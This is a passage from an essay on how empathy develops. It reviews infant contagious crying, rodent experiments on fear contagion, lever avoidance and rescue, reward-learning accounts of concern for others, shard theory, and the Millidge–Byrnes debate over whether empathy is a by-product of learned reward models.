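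A 1982 experiment by Englis and colleagues, which Heyes describes, provides some of the best evidence that association can change emotional contagion in people. When adults repeatedly had an unpleasant experience while seeing another person in distress, they came to share that person's feelings more. When the experience was pleasant, they shared those feelings less, and after only 16 trials their faces and bodily reactions showed indifference or even something like envy or sadism. The experiment doesn't show that people learned the original response, because learning can also change innate responses. Babies gape at bitter tastes from birth, for example, but many adults learn to enjoy bitter coffee.

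Heyes also notes that the children of depressed mothers are imitated less and are less empathic. However, *The typical and atypical development of empathy* reports that contagion is already weaker in depressed mothers' newborns, who have had little time to be affected by a lack of imitation. Genes or conditions in the womb may account for at least part of the difference. Engineers have built a robot that learns to match human expressions after a person has imitated its own, which shows that the mechanism can work but not that babies use it.

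### Newborns who cry when others cry

Simner (1971), Sagi and Hoffman (1976), and Martin and Clark (1982) played recorded sounds to newborns. According to Heyes, the babies cried more at another newborn's cry than at equally loud white noise, a computer-generated cry or the cries of an infant chimpanzee. Many researchers treat this as evidence that humans inherit a tendency to share distress, since newborns have had little time to learn. But learned matching predicts the same result, because even a one-day-old has heard itself cry, and only the other newborn's cry sounded much like its own.

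The babies in Simner's study also cried less in response to the cries of older infants, which sound different from a newborn's. Heyes argues that evolution would have had no reason to make babies respond mainly to others of their own age, but that the difference makes sense if they learned the response from their own crying. This argument is not decisive, because an inborn detector for cries might be very crude, like the one that leads a chick to approach a stuffed polecat, and might happen to work best on sounds like a newborn's.

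A baby's response to its own recorded cry should be a better test. If babies learn from hearing themselves cry, their own cry should upset them most, whereas if evolution shaped the response to other people's emotions, it should have no special effect. Heyes cites some evidence from Simner that newborns cried more at their own cry than at another baby's. Martin and Clark found the opposite, and *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* summarises the research as showing that newborns cry sooner at other newborns than at themselves. Heyes replies that Martin and Clark's babies had produced the recorded cry only 30 seconds earlier, so it may have had less effect because it was less novel. That may be right, but if novelty can explain Martin and Clark's result, Simner's is also weak evidence until someone controls for novelty.

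Another possibility is that crying upsets babies simply because it is an unpleasant noise. In *Contagious Crying Revisited*, Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies played cries for four to six minutes and that babies often became upset only after two or three. They also describe an experiment in which two-year-olds responded about equally to crying and to white noise with similar acoustic properties.

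Vreden and colleagues tried to find out whether babies react to the emotion in a cry or only to its unpleasant sound. They studied 313 babies aged 10 to 11 months from a city and a rural area in Uganda and from north-east England. The babies heard recordings of crying, laughing and babbling, and an artificial siren that rose and fell in loudness like a cry. The researchers filmed the babies' reactions and used a thermal camera to measure the temperature of their noses, which changes with emotional arousal because blood flow to the skin changes. The babies reacted more strongly to crying than to the siren on both measures, so unpleasant noise can't be the whole explanation.

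The temperature result is harder to interpret than the behaviour. Laughter also changed nose temperature more than the siren did, and the researchers counted changes in either direction, so the measure shows arousal but not necessarily distress. Ten-month-olds have also had plenty of time to learn such responses. Contagion may be weaker in everyday life, since *The typical and atypical development of empathy* describes toddlers under three who mostly seemed indifferent when a classmate cried.

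For faces, the case for an inborn link long rested on newborn imitation. In 1977 Meltzoff and Moore reported that newborns copied adults' facial gestures, such as sticking out the tongue, which would require an inborn connection between how a facial movement looks and how it feels to make. In 2016 Oostenbroek and colleagues tested more than 100 babies on 11 gestures at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. Excited babies may stick out their tongues at almost anything, so the researchers compared how often babies made a gesture after seeing it and after seeing a different one, and found no evidence of imitation.

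This result favours Heyes, because if babies learn to match the expressions they see to the ones they feel, newborns should not yet link the two, and this prediction is clearest for faces. The result doesn't rule out an inborn response to cries, because genes could more easily connect a circuit to a type of sound than to the match between a face the baby sees and its own face, which it can only feel.

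### Rats that know what a shock feels like

Researchers can control whether a rat has ever felt an electric shock, whereas they can't stop a human baby from hearing itself cry. In 1959 Church measured how much rats reduced their bar pressing, a sign of anxiety, when another rat received shocks. Heyes cites this as evidence that rats become afraid in response to another rat's fear only if they have been shocked themselves. Preston and de Waal describe a more gradual pattern, in which rats that had earlier been shocked at the same time as another rat reacted most, and those shocked separately reacted less. Rats that had never been shocked also reacted, but they soon got used to it.

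In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, Atsak, Orre and colleagues (2011) gave some female rats foot shocks and later placed each rat, shocked or not, in a different chamber next to a cagemate that received five shocks. The rats that had been shocked earlier froze, as frightened rats do, while the others didn't freeze significantly more than they had before the cagemate's shocks. The cagemates also froze more when the rat witnessing their shocks had been shocked earlier.

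Results in mice conflict. Sanders, Mayford and Jeste (2013) found in *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice Are Triggered by Recognition of a Shared Experience* that mice froze when another mouse was shocked only if they had received similar shocks themselves the day before. But an earlier experiment had found strong freezing in mice without that experience. Atsak and colleagues suggest that more intense or frequent shocks to the cagemate might also have affected the inexperienced rats in their own study.

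*Freezing Displayed by Others Is a Learned Cue of Danger* (Cruz, Heinemans and colleagues, 2020) tested whether shocks might just make a rat jumpy in general, without teaching it anything about other rats. The same group had already found that a rat that has experienced shocks freezes when a cagemate does, because it no longer hears the cagemate moving. In the new experiments, rats learned to respond to another's freezing only if they had themselves frozen during the session in which they received shocks. As Cruz explained to SciTechDaily, rats removed from the box straight after the shock, before they could freeze, did not learn. Neither did rats that froze without a shock. Rats did learn when the researchers used light to control their neurons and make them freeze, and paired this with a shock.

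This is good evidence for the learning process that Heyes proposes, at least for freezing. The rat learns what freezing means from its own freezing and then applies what it learned to other rats. Pain squeaks may work the same way, but the experiments in *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats* couldn't distinguish this kind of learning from general jumpiness.

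### Contagion as an alarm

A rat that fears silence may have learned only that silence means danger to itself. Keysers and Gazzola (2023), in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, think that fear contagion evolved largely because an animal that becomes afraid when its neighbour does can prepare for a threat before meeting it. This would explain why rats catch fear even from strangers, and why many animals flee at the alarm calls of other species, which they have no reason to look after. When researchers reactivated neurons that had been active while a rat watched another animal receive shocks, the rat showed defensive behaviour even when it was alone.

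*Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats* leaves open whether the observing rat freezes because it is scared or becomes scared because it froze. Keysers and Gazzola think that an emotion passes between the animals and that the observer isn't just copying its neighbour. Observers don't copy the jumps of a rat that is receiving shocks, and they hide or run away instead of freezing if they can. We would expect this flexibility from fear, but it doesn't show whether the fear is conscious.

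In rats, the anterior cingulate cortex, a fold near the centre of the brain, seems to respond to both the animal's own pain and the pain of others. IASP's *Cells in the rat anterior cingulate cortex encode felt and observed pain* describes neurons there that respond both when a rat is in pain and when it witnesses another's pain. Silencing the region stopped rats from becoming distressed by others' pain. The corresponding region in humans is active when people see someone in pain. These neurons fit the perception-action model well, but learning could equally have produced their double response. Heyes acknowledges that researchers had not tested this possibility for the brain areas that handle feelings.

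### Levers that hurt a neighbour

Even if contagion evolved as an alarm, it might change how animals treat each other. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) let rats press either of two levers for a sugar pellet, one lever stiffer than the other. Once a rat showed a preference for one lever, pressing it also shocked a rat in the next compartment. All 24 rats in the main experiment had received a few shocks themselves beforehand.

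Nine of the 24 rats clearly switched away from the lever that shocked their neighbour, using it 25% to 80% less than before. In a comparison group of 14 rats whose levers never shocked anyone, one switched. In another group of eight, whose neighbours received shocks at times unrelated to the lever, none switched. The neighbours in that group were similarly distressed, so the rats that switched must have been responding to the consequences of their own actions.

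The learning rule fits this behaviour fairly well. Another rat's pain acts as a small punishment, which lowers the learned value of the lever. Most of the switching happened in the first session, when the pain was unexpected and the prediction error therefore largest. Switchers were also slower to collect their food after shocking their neighbour. Fourteen rats that had never felt a shock showed no reliable change as a group, which again suggests that the rats' own experience matters.

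A larger reward could outweigh the aversion. Three of seven rats gave up a lever that delivered two pellets for a harmless one that delivered one, but none of 11 gave up a lever that delivered three. Rats with several hundred extra practice trials didn't switch reliably either, perhaps because pressing the lever had become a habit. Some monkeys have given up much more food. Preston and de Waal describe a 1964 experiment in which two-thirds of rhesus monkeys accepted half as much food to avoid shocking another monkey. One of the others stopped pulling the food chains for 5 days, and another for 12.

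Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues also injected a drug that silenced the anterior cingulate cortex in some rats. These rats continued to press the harmful lever more than rats that had received salt water, although they froze a normal amount and collected their food as usual. The same region seems to be necessary both for sharing another's pain and for avoiding actions that cause it. The obvious interpretation is that rats avoid the lever because their neighbour's pain is unpleasant for them, which in a person we would call personal distress.

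### Freeing and comforting companions

Rescue requires a rat to act, whereas it can avoid a lever just by doing something else. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues let rats free a cagemate from a closed container, as in the experiment that Thomasy describes. Chen, Han and Yin (2023) recount in *Why help others?* that the free rats opened the door more for a trapped cagemate than for a toy rat or an empty container. When a second container held chocolate, they freed their companion and shared the chocolate.

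A rat that frees its cagemate may do so for company, which rodents find rewarding. Ben-Ami Bartal's group found that rats still opened the door when the two animals couldn't meet afterwards. Chen and colleagues describe a later experiment that tested this explanation with a rat standing in water. A free rat could pull a chain to let the wet one into a dry compartment that the helper couldn't reach. Helpers pulled the chain and became faster with practice, but not when the wet compartment was empty or held a toy. They helped less when the task became harder.

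The desire for company therefore can't explain all rescues. But letting a rat out of the water also ends its distress signals, so the helper may have learned to pull the chain because this made the helper itself feel better. In a similar experiment, rats that had been in the water themselves learned to help faster. They may have understood the other rat's trouble, or only found its distress more unpleasant.

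Contagion is also not enough to produce rescue. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported in 2014 that a rat's willingness to help depends on which rats it has lived with. According to Keysers and Gazzola, rats catch fear from rats of other strains but seem to free only trapped rats of the strain they grew up with. Kin selection and reciprocity could explain why rats limit help that takes effort or risk, whereas another rat's fear is a useful warning of danger whatever its strain.

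Some rodents also comfort each other. In 2016 Burkett and colleagues found that prairie voles groom a companion that has been stressed, and that this behaviour depends on oxytocin. Keysers and Gazzola note that such grooming calms the recipient. It may also benefit the groomer, because a distressed rodent gives off chemical signals about danger that others can detect only at close range.

Research groups reported in 2025 that mice also groom unconscious companions and lick or bite around their mouths. An unconscious mouse doesn't squeal or struggle, so it shows no obvious distress for its companion to catch. Its stillness may be alarming, but the rats in the experiments by Cruz and colleagues froze in response to stillness. Contagion therefore seems a poor explanation of the mice's behaviour, though it is unclear whether they are trying to help.

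Keysers and Gazzola consider it too early to conclude that rodents feel empathic concern. An animal that has caught another's distress can often relieve its own by leaving. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which free rats took longer to release a trapped companion when they could retreat into a dark chamber. Rats like dark places anyway, so escaping distress may not fully explain the delay. In one experiment from the 1960s, a rat that saw another hanging in a harness pressed a bar to lower it to the ground and stayed close by. In a second experiment from that decade, the observer saw a rat that was squealing and jumping from electric shocks. It didn't press the bar that would have stopped the shocks, but went to the farthest corner and crouched there without moving.

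## Learning to care because another's happiness brings reward

The rat that crouched in the far corner may well have caught its neighbour's fear, but the fear only gave it a reason to get away. People go out of their way to make others happy even when nobody is in distress. For example, a grandfather hides coins in the garden for the children to find. On one account, concern for others begins with pleasure in their happiness. Other people's joy regularly comes before good things for a child, so the child's brain learns to treat that joy as good, by the same rule that gave the mother's smile its value. Eventually the child wants other people to be happy even when their happiness brings no further reward.

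Children have plenty of chances to learn this at home. A father gets down on the floor and plays with his daughter when he comes home in a good mood, but not when he comes home miserable. His happiness predicts a reward for her and his misery predicts the lack of one, so she should come to like seeing him happy and dislike seeing him miserable.

The account resembles Heyes's theory of learned matching, except that the child need not share the other person's emotion while learning. The emotion only has to predict something good or bad for the child. Often both happen at once, as when a father's happiness predicts that he will play with his daughter and she is happy too. But learned matching mainly explains why feelings spread. Learning to value another person's happiness also gives people a reason to bring it about, since they will work for what they value.

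### Sweets and explanations

Justin Aronfreed, a psychologist who ran conditioning experiments with children in the 1960s, was an early supporter of this kind of account. Olejnik (1971) reports in *Antecedents of Generosity in Nursery School Children* that Aronfreed and David Rosenhan both argued that children learn altruism by being reinforced for it over time and by developing a way to reward themselves. Self-reward matters because most kind acts bring no outside reward. If a boy's grandmother has often smiled at him just before hugging him, he may feel some of the pleasure of a hug whenever he makes her smile, even if no hug follows.

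Bryan and Midlarsky (1967), in *Training Charity in Children*, tested whether an adult's joy could lead children to give up sweets. They put each of 160 girls from the first four grades through one of ten training programmes. The girls gave up M&Ms when they had a warm relationship with the experimenter and she showed how much their sacrifice pleased her. Neither warmth alone nor expressions of joy alone worked better than no training.

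Conditioning predicts this pattern, because the woman's joy should gain value only if it comes with something the girl already likes. A girl might also have given up her sweets to keep the woman's approval, but the training also affected how much the girls later donated anonymously, when giving could not win anyone's approval. Bryan and Midlarsky concluded that the girls had temporarily adopted a norm of self-sacrifice.

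Evidence from families is less clear. Olejnik lists several studies in which generous or altruistic children tended to have warm parents, which fits this account but also many other explanations. In Olejnik's own study, 78 four-year-olds each received 18 M&Ms and could put some in a donation can for "needy children" while the experimenter was out of the room. They gave away about four on average. Children whose fathers put more emphasis on rewarding good behaviour gave more, but mothers' emphasis had no significant effect. The study tests the account only indirectly, since a parent who rewards good behaviour isn't necessarily one whose happiness brings good things for the child.

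The psychologist Martin Hoffman gave more weight to what parents say. In *Empathy and Moral Development*, Hoffman (2000) describes empathy as feeling what fits another person's situation rather than one's own, and examines how it interacts with parents' behaviour to produce moral standards that children hold as their own. According to a Macmillan textbook, even infants respond to other people's feelings, and once children understand language, parents can point out how the children's actions affect those feelings. Hoffman called this kind of discipline *induction*. In 1963 he found that mothers who used it more had more considerate children, though considerate children may also be easier to reason with.

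Suppose a boy snatches a spade from a girl in a sandpit and she cries. If his father shouts at him, the boy may learn only not to snatch things when his father is watching. If his father instead explains that she is crying because she was still using the spade, the boy can connect his discomfort at the crying with her feelings and with what he did. The explanation can change what he is thinking about when he feels bad, and so which thought takes on a negative value, even though it is neither a reward nor a punishment. Induction is therefore consistent with reward learning, but the child must be able to understand both the explanation and the girl's feelings.

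### A cartoon character's good and bad days

People care about a friend's happiness even when they can't see her face, so they probably don't associate reward only with signs of happiness such as smiles. Zhang and Hackel (2025), in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, propose that people can also associate reward directly with the abstract idea that someone is happy. They tested this in four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States.

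Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care* describes an experiment in which participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday highs and lows, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show that the participant had gained or lost. For some participants the pairing was *congruent*, so they gained when the character was happy and lost when the character was unhappy. For others it was *incongruent*, with the gains and losses reversed.

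The participants then saw the same character in new scenes, with no gains or losses. Those who had learned from congruent pairings reported more empathic feelings towards the character. If the value had attached only to the picture of the dog, it would not have carried over to the new scenes.

In another test, people who had learned to associate the character's happiness with gains worked harder to earn rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions. Measuring effort is useful because people can say they feel empathy without being moved to do anything. But the rewards were their own, so the result doesn't show that they were working for the character.

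In the last experiment, participants chose digital gift cards for the character, knowing which ones the character would like. Sometimes they had to give up points to choose the gift the character preferred. People with congruent training were more likely to choose it anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing something else. If they had valued the character's happiness only as a sign of points to come, they should have taken the points. Their choices also depended on what they knew about the character's tastes, so a response to smiling faces is a poor explanation for them.

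Wachtel calls the effect subtle, and there are other ways to explain it. Someone who gains whenever the character is happy may decide that the character is a teammate. That would be a conscious judgement, which Pavlovian learning does not require. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, although few people would think to fake a hesitation.

The difference between the congruent and incongruent training groups could mean that congruent pairings increased empathy, that incongruent pairings reduced it, or both. A reduction would not be surprising, given the indifference and spite in the experiment by Englis and colleagues. The researchers who compared the two kinds of training suggest that empathy grows more easily in families, classrooms and teams, where one person's success often benefits everyone, than in competitive settings.

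### From adults to children

These experiments are some of the best evidence that reward can attach to a thought about someone else's mind. Turner argued that genes could not connect this kind of thought to an inborn circuit. If Zhang and Hackel are right, genes don't need to, because a person first learns what happiness is, and ordinary reward learning then gives value to the idea that a particular person is happy.

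But the participants were adults who had cared about other people for decades. The experiments show that pairing can change how much an adult cares about a new character, not that a child's first concern for anyone arises this way. The adults may already have had a general concern for others, whatever its source, which the gains and losses only strengthened or weakened. A short online experiment also can't show whether the effect would last for months, or whether many years of such pairings would produce something like a daughter's love for her father.

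A young baby also has no idea of happiness that reward could make valuable. Its learning has to begin with smiles, voices and touch, and the idea of happiness has to gain value later. This is difficult because, if a child thinks of his mother as happy only while she is smiling at him, the smile already predicts whatever comes next, and the thought that she is happy should gain no more value than the new bib did.

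A possible solution is that the thought often comes before the smile. A five-year-old wrapping a present for his mother can imagine her pleasure hours before she smiles. Value could then move back from the smile to the thought, as it moved from the smile to the footsteps on the stairs. The thought can also be useful when he can't see a smile. If he hears his mother laughing on the phone, for example, he can judge that it's a good moment to ask for a biscuit. On this version of the account, concern for other people's happiness should develop alongside the ability to think about their minds. The experiments with adults aren't enough to test this, which would require studies that follow children for years.

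The account also doesn't easily explain concern for people whose happiness has never predicted a reward, such as the strangers in the shock experiments. The value might spread from familiar people to people in general. In the cartoon experiments it spread from old scenes to new ones, but the new scenes showed the same character, so they don't test whether learning about one person increases concern for another.

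### Catching empathy from other people

Children can also learn by watching how others treat someone in need. Olejnik reports some evidence that when parents directly rewarded altruism, the effects faded over time, while the effects of setting an example lasted longer. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, studied this kind of influence in adults and proposed how it might proceed from one observation to the next.

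In their main experiment, 52 women watched videos of people receiving electrical stimulation, some of it painful, and rated how bad they themselves felt from 0 to 100. They then watched more videos, each time guessing how bad another observer had felt about the same person's pain before seeing that observer's supposed rating. An algorithm actually generated these ratings, setting them above the participant's own earlier ratings for half of the women and below them for the other half.

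Zhou and colleagues modelled these guesses with a version of the one-line learning rule:

guess ← guess + α(observed rating − guess)

Suppose a woman guesses 50 and sees a rating of 70. Her error is 20, and if α is 0.3, her next guess will be 56. In the model, her rating of how she feels herself also changes with a weighted sum of her errors so far, with older errors counting for less. If the discount is 0.5, the latest error counts in full, the one before it half and the one before that a quarter.

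Women came to report feeling worse about other people's pain after watching a strongly affected observer, and less bad after watching an unmoved one. The changes remained when the women watched new people in pain without seeing anyone else's ratings. In brain scans, the anterior insula, whose activity had tracked the women's ratings from the start, became more responsive to others' pain in the first group and less responsive in the second. The model explained only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the women's ratings from one video to the next, so many other things affected how they felt.

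To check whether participants gave high numbers simply because they kept seeing them, the researchers told another group that the ratings came from a computer. This group learned to predict the ratings just as well, but the ratings had less influence on their own feelings. Two further experiments repeated the main result, one with participants alone in a room and one in which they did not have to guess. Women who scored higher on questionnaires about conformity or wanting to look good did not change more than the others.

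The evidence on helping is weaker. The women who watched a strongly affected observer said they would spend 26 minutes helping the person in pain, up from 21 before. Those who watched an unmoved observer showed no reliable change, but they had offered more time to begin with, so the two groups ended up within two minutes of each other. The study also measured only what the women said they would do. Within each group, though, the women whose feelings increased most tended to add more time to their offers.

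This form of learning doesn't obviously involve reward. The error in the model is the difference between the rating a participant expected and the one she saw, and nobody gained or lost anything. Matching other people may be rewarding in itself, or people may treat another observer's reaction as information about how bad the pain is. The women who watched a strongly affected observer did come to think the pain was more intense. The scale measured how bad they felt, so the experiment may have spread personal distress as much as empathic concern.

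### Closeness that lasts after the pain stops

Grit Hein of the University of Würzburg, who worked on that study, also worked on an experiment about how empathy brings people closer. In *Connected in bad times and in good times*, Saulin, Ting and colleagues (2024) had women watch another person who was very likely to receive painful stimulation. In a later block of trials, the pain became unlikely. The women rated how close they felt to that person throughout the experiment.

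The women felt closer to the other person even though that person was often in pain. This is puzzling if a learned value simply reflects what a cue predicts. Some rats avoided a lever that hurt their neighbour, so one might expect people to avoid someone whose presence means watching pain. Sharing the pain evidently had some other effect on these women.

Their closeness also resisted extinction, persisting even when the pain became rare, and a second study found the same. According to the researchers' model, prediction errors from seeing the other person's pain create closeness, and a different signal, from seeing that person's relief, then maintains it. Under the one-line rule, a learned value can only fall when an expected event stops happening, but the absence of a friend's expected pain is good news. A control study on reciprocity suggested that this switch between signals is specific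 to closeness that comes from empathy.

This is one way reward learning could explain a bond that lasts, at least for a while. Pain became rare in the later block but did not disappear, so the women were still occasionally reminded of it. A block of trials is also much shorter than a friendship. And feeling close to someone is different from wanting things to go well for them, although the two often go together.

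If relief is rewarding, it could also teach people how to comfort each other, which even someone who cares a great deal may not know how to do. *Adaptive Empathy* proposes that people adjust their responses to someone in distress using that person's feedback. For example, a girl might find that jokes cheer up her brother but make her sister cry harder, and learn to tell them only to him.

### Shard theory

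In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner extended this way of thinking to human values in general. They proposed *shard theory* to explain how people come to value things that, Turner argues, genes can't specify. A shard is an influence on decisions that forms through reward in certain contexts and becomes active in those contexts. In a simple example from Pope and Turner, a baby tastes juice, enjoys it and becomes more likely to reach for a juice pouch the next time one is in sight.

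*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the AI safety research centre CHAI, applies the theory to friendship. When you see your friend smile, your brain produces a reward signal. It then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet her or to tell her a joke. Computer scientists call this step *credit assignment*. The strengthening also generalises to similar thoughts. After this has happened enough times, you have a "friendship-shard", which pushes you towards spending time with your friend when she is nearby.

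Several shards can be active at once, and each favours the kinds of plans that reward has strengthened. On a Friday evening, one shard may favour seeing your friend while another favours an early night. In the theory, most shards concern things in a person's learned picture of the world, such as the friend herself, rather than reward itself. The theory uses this to explain why most people don't devote their lives to maximising their own pleasure.

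The theory explains well why people's generosity varies between situations. If reward builds concern separately in different contexts, the same man may be patient with his children and rude to waiters. But unless the theory specifies in advance which contexts will activate which shards, it can fit almost any pattern of behaviour after the fact.

The friend's smile also explains less about concern than it may seem to. So far, the friendship-shard only makes you seek your friend's company. To produce concern, reward would have to strengthen thoughts about her welfare, such as noticing that she was cold before you lent her your coat. Flattery and white lies produce smiles too. Supporters of the theory reply that this need not create a taste for deceiving people, because what reward strengthens depends on what the person was thinking at the time. That seems right, but then a smile can build quite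 different values in two people, and the theory needs a fuller account of what determines which values form.

Critics also object that shard theory neglects *top-down* influences on learning, meaning the effects of conscious goals, beliefs and reasoning. Besides learning through conditioning, people imitate others from infancy and learn a great deal from what they are told, and most of the ideas behind their long-term plans probably come from these two sources. Conscious thought can also connect experiences from different parts of life into a single view, so values may be less tied to particular contexts than the theory suggests.

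A defender can answer that conscious goals are shards too. A wish to be healthy may lead someone to walk home by a route that avoids the sweet shop. The critics accept that such goals influence behaviour, but point out that other desires often override them, which is why dieting is hard. Their objection is mainly about where the goals come from, and it applies to concern for others as much as to avoiding sweets. A man who learns that his bad-tempered neighbour lost his wife last month may feel sorry for him at once, even if the neighbour has never given him a reason to smile. The man may have learned through reward, long ago, to care about grieving people. But he saw his neighbour as one of them only because he heard and understood the news, much as the father's explanation in the sandpit led the boy to think about the girl.

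## Whether empathy is a side effect of how brains predict reward

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge, who works on machine learning and neuroscience, argues that a brain that learns to predict its own rewards and pains will mistakenly predict some for other people's experiences too. This could explain why a man would feel sorry for a bereaved neighbour whose happiness had never brought him anything. Empathy would then be a side effect of how mammals learn and wouldn't have had to evolve separately, though evolution may have strengthened it in some cases and suppressed it in others.

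### How the prediction could spill over

Millidge starts from a mismatch between inborn reward signals, which carry very little information, perhaps a single number at a time, and the cortex's picture of the world, which can be in an enormous number of states. Nobody lives long enough to try them all, so the brain has to estimate how good or bad most situations are from the few it has experienced. For example, a girl who has burned her hand on a stove can predict that touching a hot iron would hurt too. The brain also needs these estimates for planning, because plans involve things that haven't happened yet.

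The next premise is that the brain represents "I am hurt" and "you are hurt" in similar ways. This is efficient because the brain can learn what pain is once and then keep track of who has it. Completely separate concepts for its own pain and other people's would require about twice the storage and twice the experience. Millidge explains mirror neurons in the same way. These neurons respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing, as we would expect of neurons that represent an action regardless of who performs it.

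Finally, the estimates generalise, so similar situations get similar values. If "I am hurt" has a strongly negative learned value and "you are hurt" involves many of the same neurons, the second thought also gets some of that negative value. A person then has a reason to prevent someone else's pain, even though every reward signal they ever received was about their own body.

Millidge acknowledges that this idea is close to Preston and de Waal's perception-action model, but sees its contribution as explaining why the matching would arise even if no special ability for it had evolved. The idea also differs from learned matching because it doesn't require your pain and mine to have ever occurred together.

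The spillover could happen in two learning systems. One, which involves the dopamine neurons of the midbrain, learns values and guides choices, and spillover there would make people want to help. The other, centred on the amygdala, learns when to flinch or tense up, and spillover there would make people wince when someone else hits a thumb with a hammer. Understanding other minds is a separate ability, which a brain would learn simply because predicting people is useful. It could become very good at this without caring about anyone.

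### What we should see if this is right

If similar representations cause empathy, people should feel more of it for those who resemble them. Millidge points out that people empathise more with members of their own groups and with species more closely related to humans. Empathy should also vary in degree, because similarity does. Nearly all mammals, and probably birds, should show some empathy, since they all combine inborn reward circuits with a general-purpose learner.

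These predictions hold up reasonably well, but they only slightly favour Millidge's account over its rivals. Kin selection also predicts more concern for close relatives. Rats seem to free trapped rats of the strain they grew up with, which suggests familiarity can matter more than likeness to oneself. Millidge also cites rats that won't pull a lever for food if it shocks another rat, but most of the rats in the experiment by Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues didn't clearly switch away from such a lever.

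Millidge explains missing empathy by proposing that evolution and learning can suppress it. In a brain-recording study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents, both groups at first responded empathically to both sides, then inhibited their response to the other side a fraction of a second later. This order fits the idea that empathy comes first and suppression is added. But adolescents have had many years to learn the initial empathic response as well as the inhibition.

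### Tofu, feta and Ahmed's lunch

Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the argument is obviously flawed. Tofu and feta look alike and you can pick up both with a fork, but no adult likes feta because they like tofu. We taste them separately and form separate opinions. Eating tofu yourself and watching your friend Ahmed eat it both involve tofu, but only when you eat it yourself do you taste it, have to chew and end up full. Nobody confuses the two, so there's no reason for feelings about one to carry over to the other.

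To predict well, your brain must distinguish your lunch from Ahmed's, because they have different consequences. It can then learn a different value for each. Each time Ahmed's lunch leads you to expect a reward, none arrives, and the prediction error lowers the value your brain assigns to his lunch.

Byrnes concedes that reward predictions would at first spill over from oneself to others. A baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but this mistake would last perhaps less than five minutes. The overlap in meaning persists, because thinking about someone else's tofu and thinking about your own both use whatever neurons represent tofu.

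### The dispute in numbers

A small extension of the one-line learning rule shows both the spillover and its correction. Suppose the brain describes a meal with three features, *eating*, *self* and *other*. Each has a weight that starts at zero, and the value of a situation is the sum of the weights of the features present. After each event, every feature that was present changes by the same amount:

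w ← w + α(r − V)

Let α be 0.5, and let a meal of my own give a reward of 1. Watching Ahmed eat gives me nothing.

| Event | Prediction error | *Eating* | *Self* | *Other* | Value of my meal | Value of Ahmed's meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I eat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ahmed eats | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| I eat | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
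| Ahmed eats | −0.125 | 0.313 | 0.625 | −0.313 | 0.938 | 0 |

After one meal of my own, I value Ahmed's meal at 0.5 without ever having seen him eat. This is Millidge's spillover. Seeing him eat once lowers the value to zero, which is Byrnes's correction. A little spillover returns each time I eat again, but it is a quarter as large as the time before and soon becomes negligible.

The correction takes a single step only because I chose a learning rate of 0.5. At a rate of 0.1, a value of 0.5 would take ten observed meals in a row to fall to about 0.05, which still isn't long for a child who eats with a family. Children see injuries less often than meals, so spillover from pain might last longer, but I would expect it to disappear well before adulthood.

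The weight of *eating* settles at about a third, and a negative weight on *other* cancels it out. The shared part of the representation therefore keeps its value, so Ahmed's lunch would become appealing again if I briefly lost track of whose it was. This may be part of what happens when people are absorbed in a film, though it is very different from sitting up all night with a sick friend.

### Dopamine when another rat eats

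Experiments on rats give some idea of how well a real reward system distinguishes self from other. In one, described in *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events*, researchers recorded a rat's dopamine while delivering a sugar pellet to that rat, to a companion behind wire mesh, or to an empty chamber. *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents* reports that watching another animal eat triggered dopamine release the first time it happened. Byrnes allows for roughly this kind of brief response. It can't be the first spillover of the rat's lifetime, though, because laboratory rats have normally seen others eat, so the novelty of the situation may have mattered more.

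In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, a cue signaled that a reward was coming, and a light then showed which rat would get it. Dopamine rose at the cue, but immediately fell back to its earlier level when the light indicated the other rat. Dopamine also rose when the other rat was shocked, perhaps from relief. Cues for a rat's own shock lower dopamine, so if that response had spilled over to the other rat's shock, dopamine should have fallen. At least in this task, the dopamine system readily distinguished between events happening to the rat itself and events happening to the other rat.

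### Attempts to save the argument

In the comments on Millidge's essay, Byrnes had already raised the same objection, using chocolate instead of tofu. Millidge accepted that much empathy fades with experience, but suggested that the brain might use the errors for more than learning. Another region could identify the person as a friend or an enemy and return a positive or negative reward signal, which would produce shared happiness in one case and schadenfreude in the other. Byrnes asked how that region would distinguish friends from enemies, and later called the answer a bit vague.

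I think that if the brain needs a further mechanism to keep empathy from being unlearned, then lasting empathy isn't just a side effect of predicting reward, even if its raw material is. Byrnes agrees that the overlap in meaning may be an ingredient, and the alternative in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* relies on inborn circuits that control when the brain learns from such errors.

Perhaps the brain can't make such fine distinctions. Byrnes admits that, as an adult, he still cringes when someone gets punched hard in the stomach, and learning ought to have removed that too. One answer is that the brain uses far more neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad than to judge whether it's time to cringe, with 10,000 times more as a guess. The other is that the brain should learn very little from false alarms, because if a flash in the corner of your eye has even a 2% chance of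 coming before a blow, it's worth tensing your stomach every time. Both answers allow for a lasting wince, and Millidge may well be right about that part of empathy, but they don't help to explain why people make sacrifices for each other.

The numerical example also shows why poor discrimination would be harmful. If *eating* were the only feature, and Ahmed and I took turns to eat, the value of his meals would never disappear, but would swing between one third and two thirds. The value of my own meals would do the same, and an animal that permanently undervalued its own food would be at a serious disadvantage.

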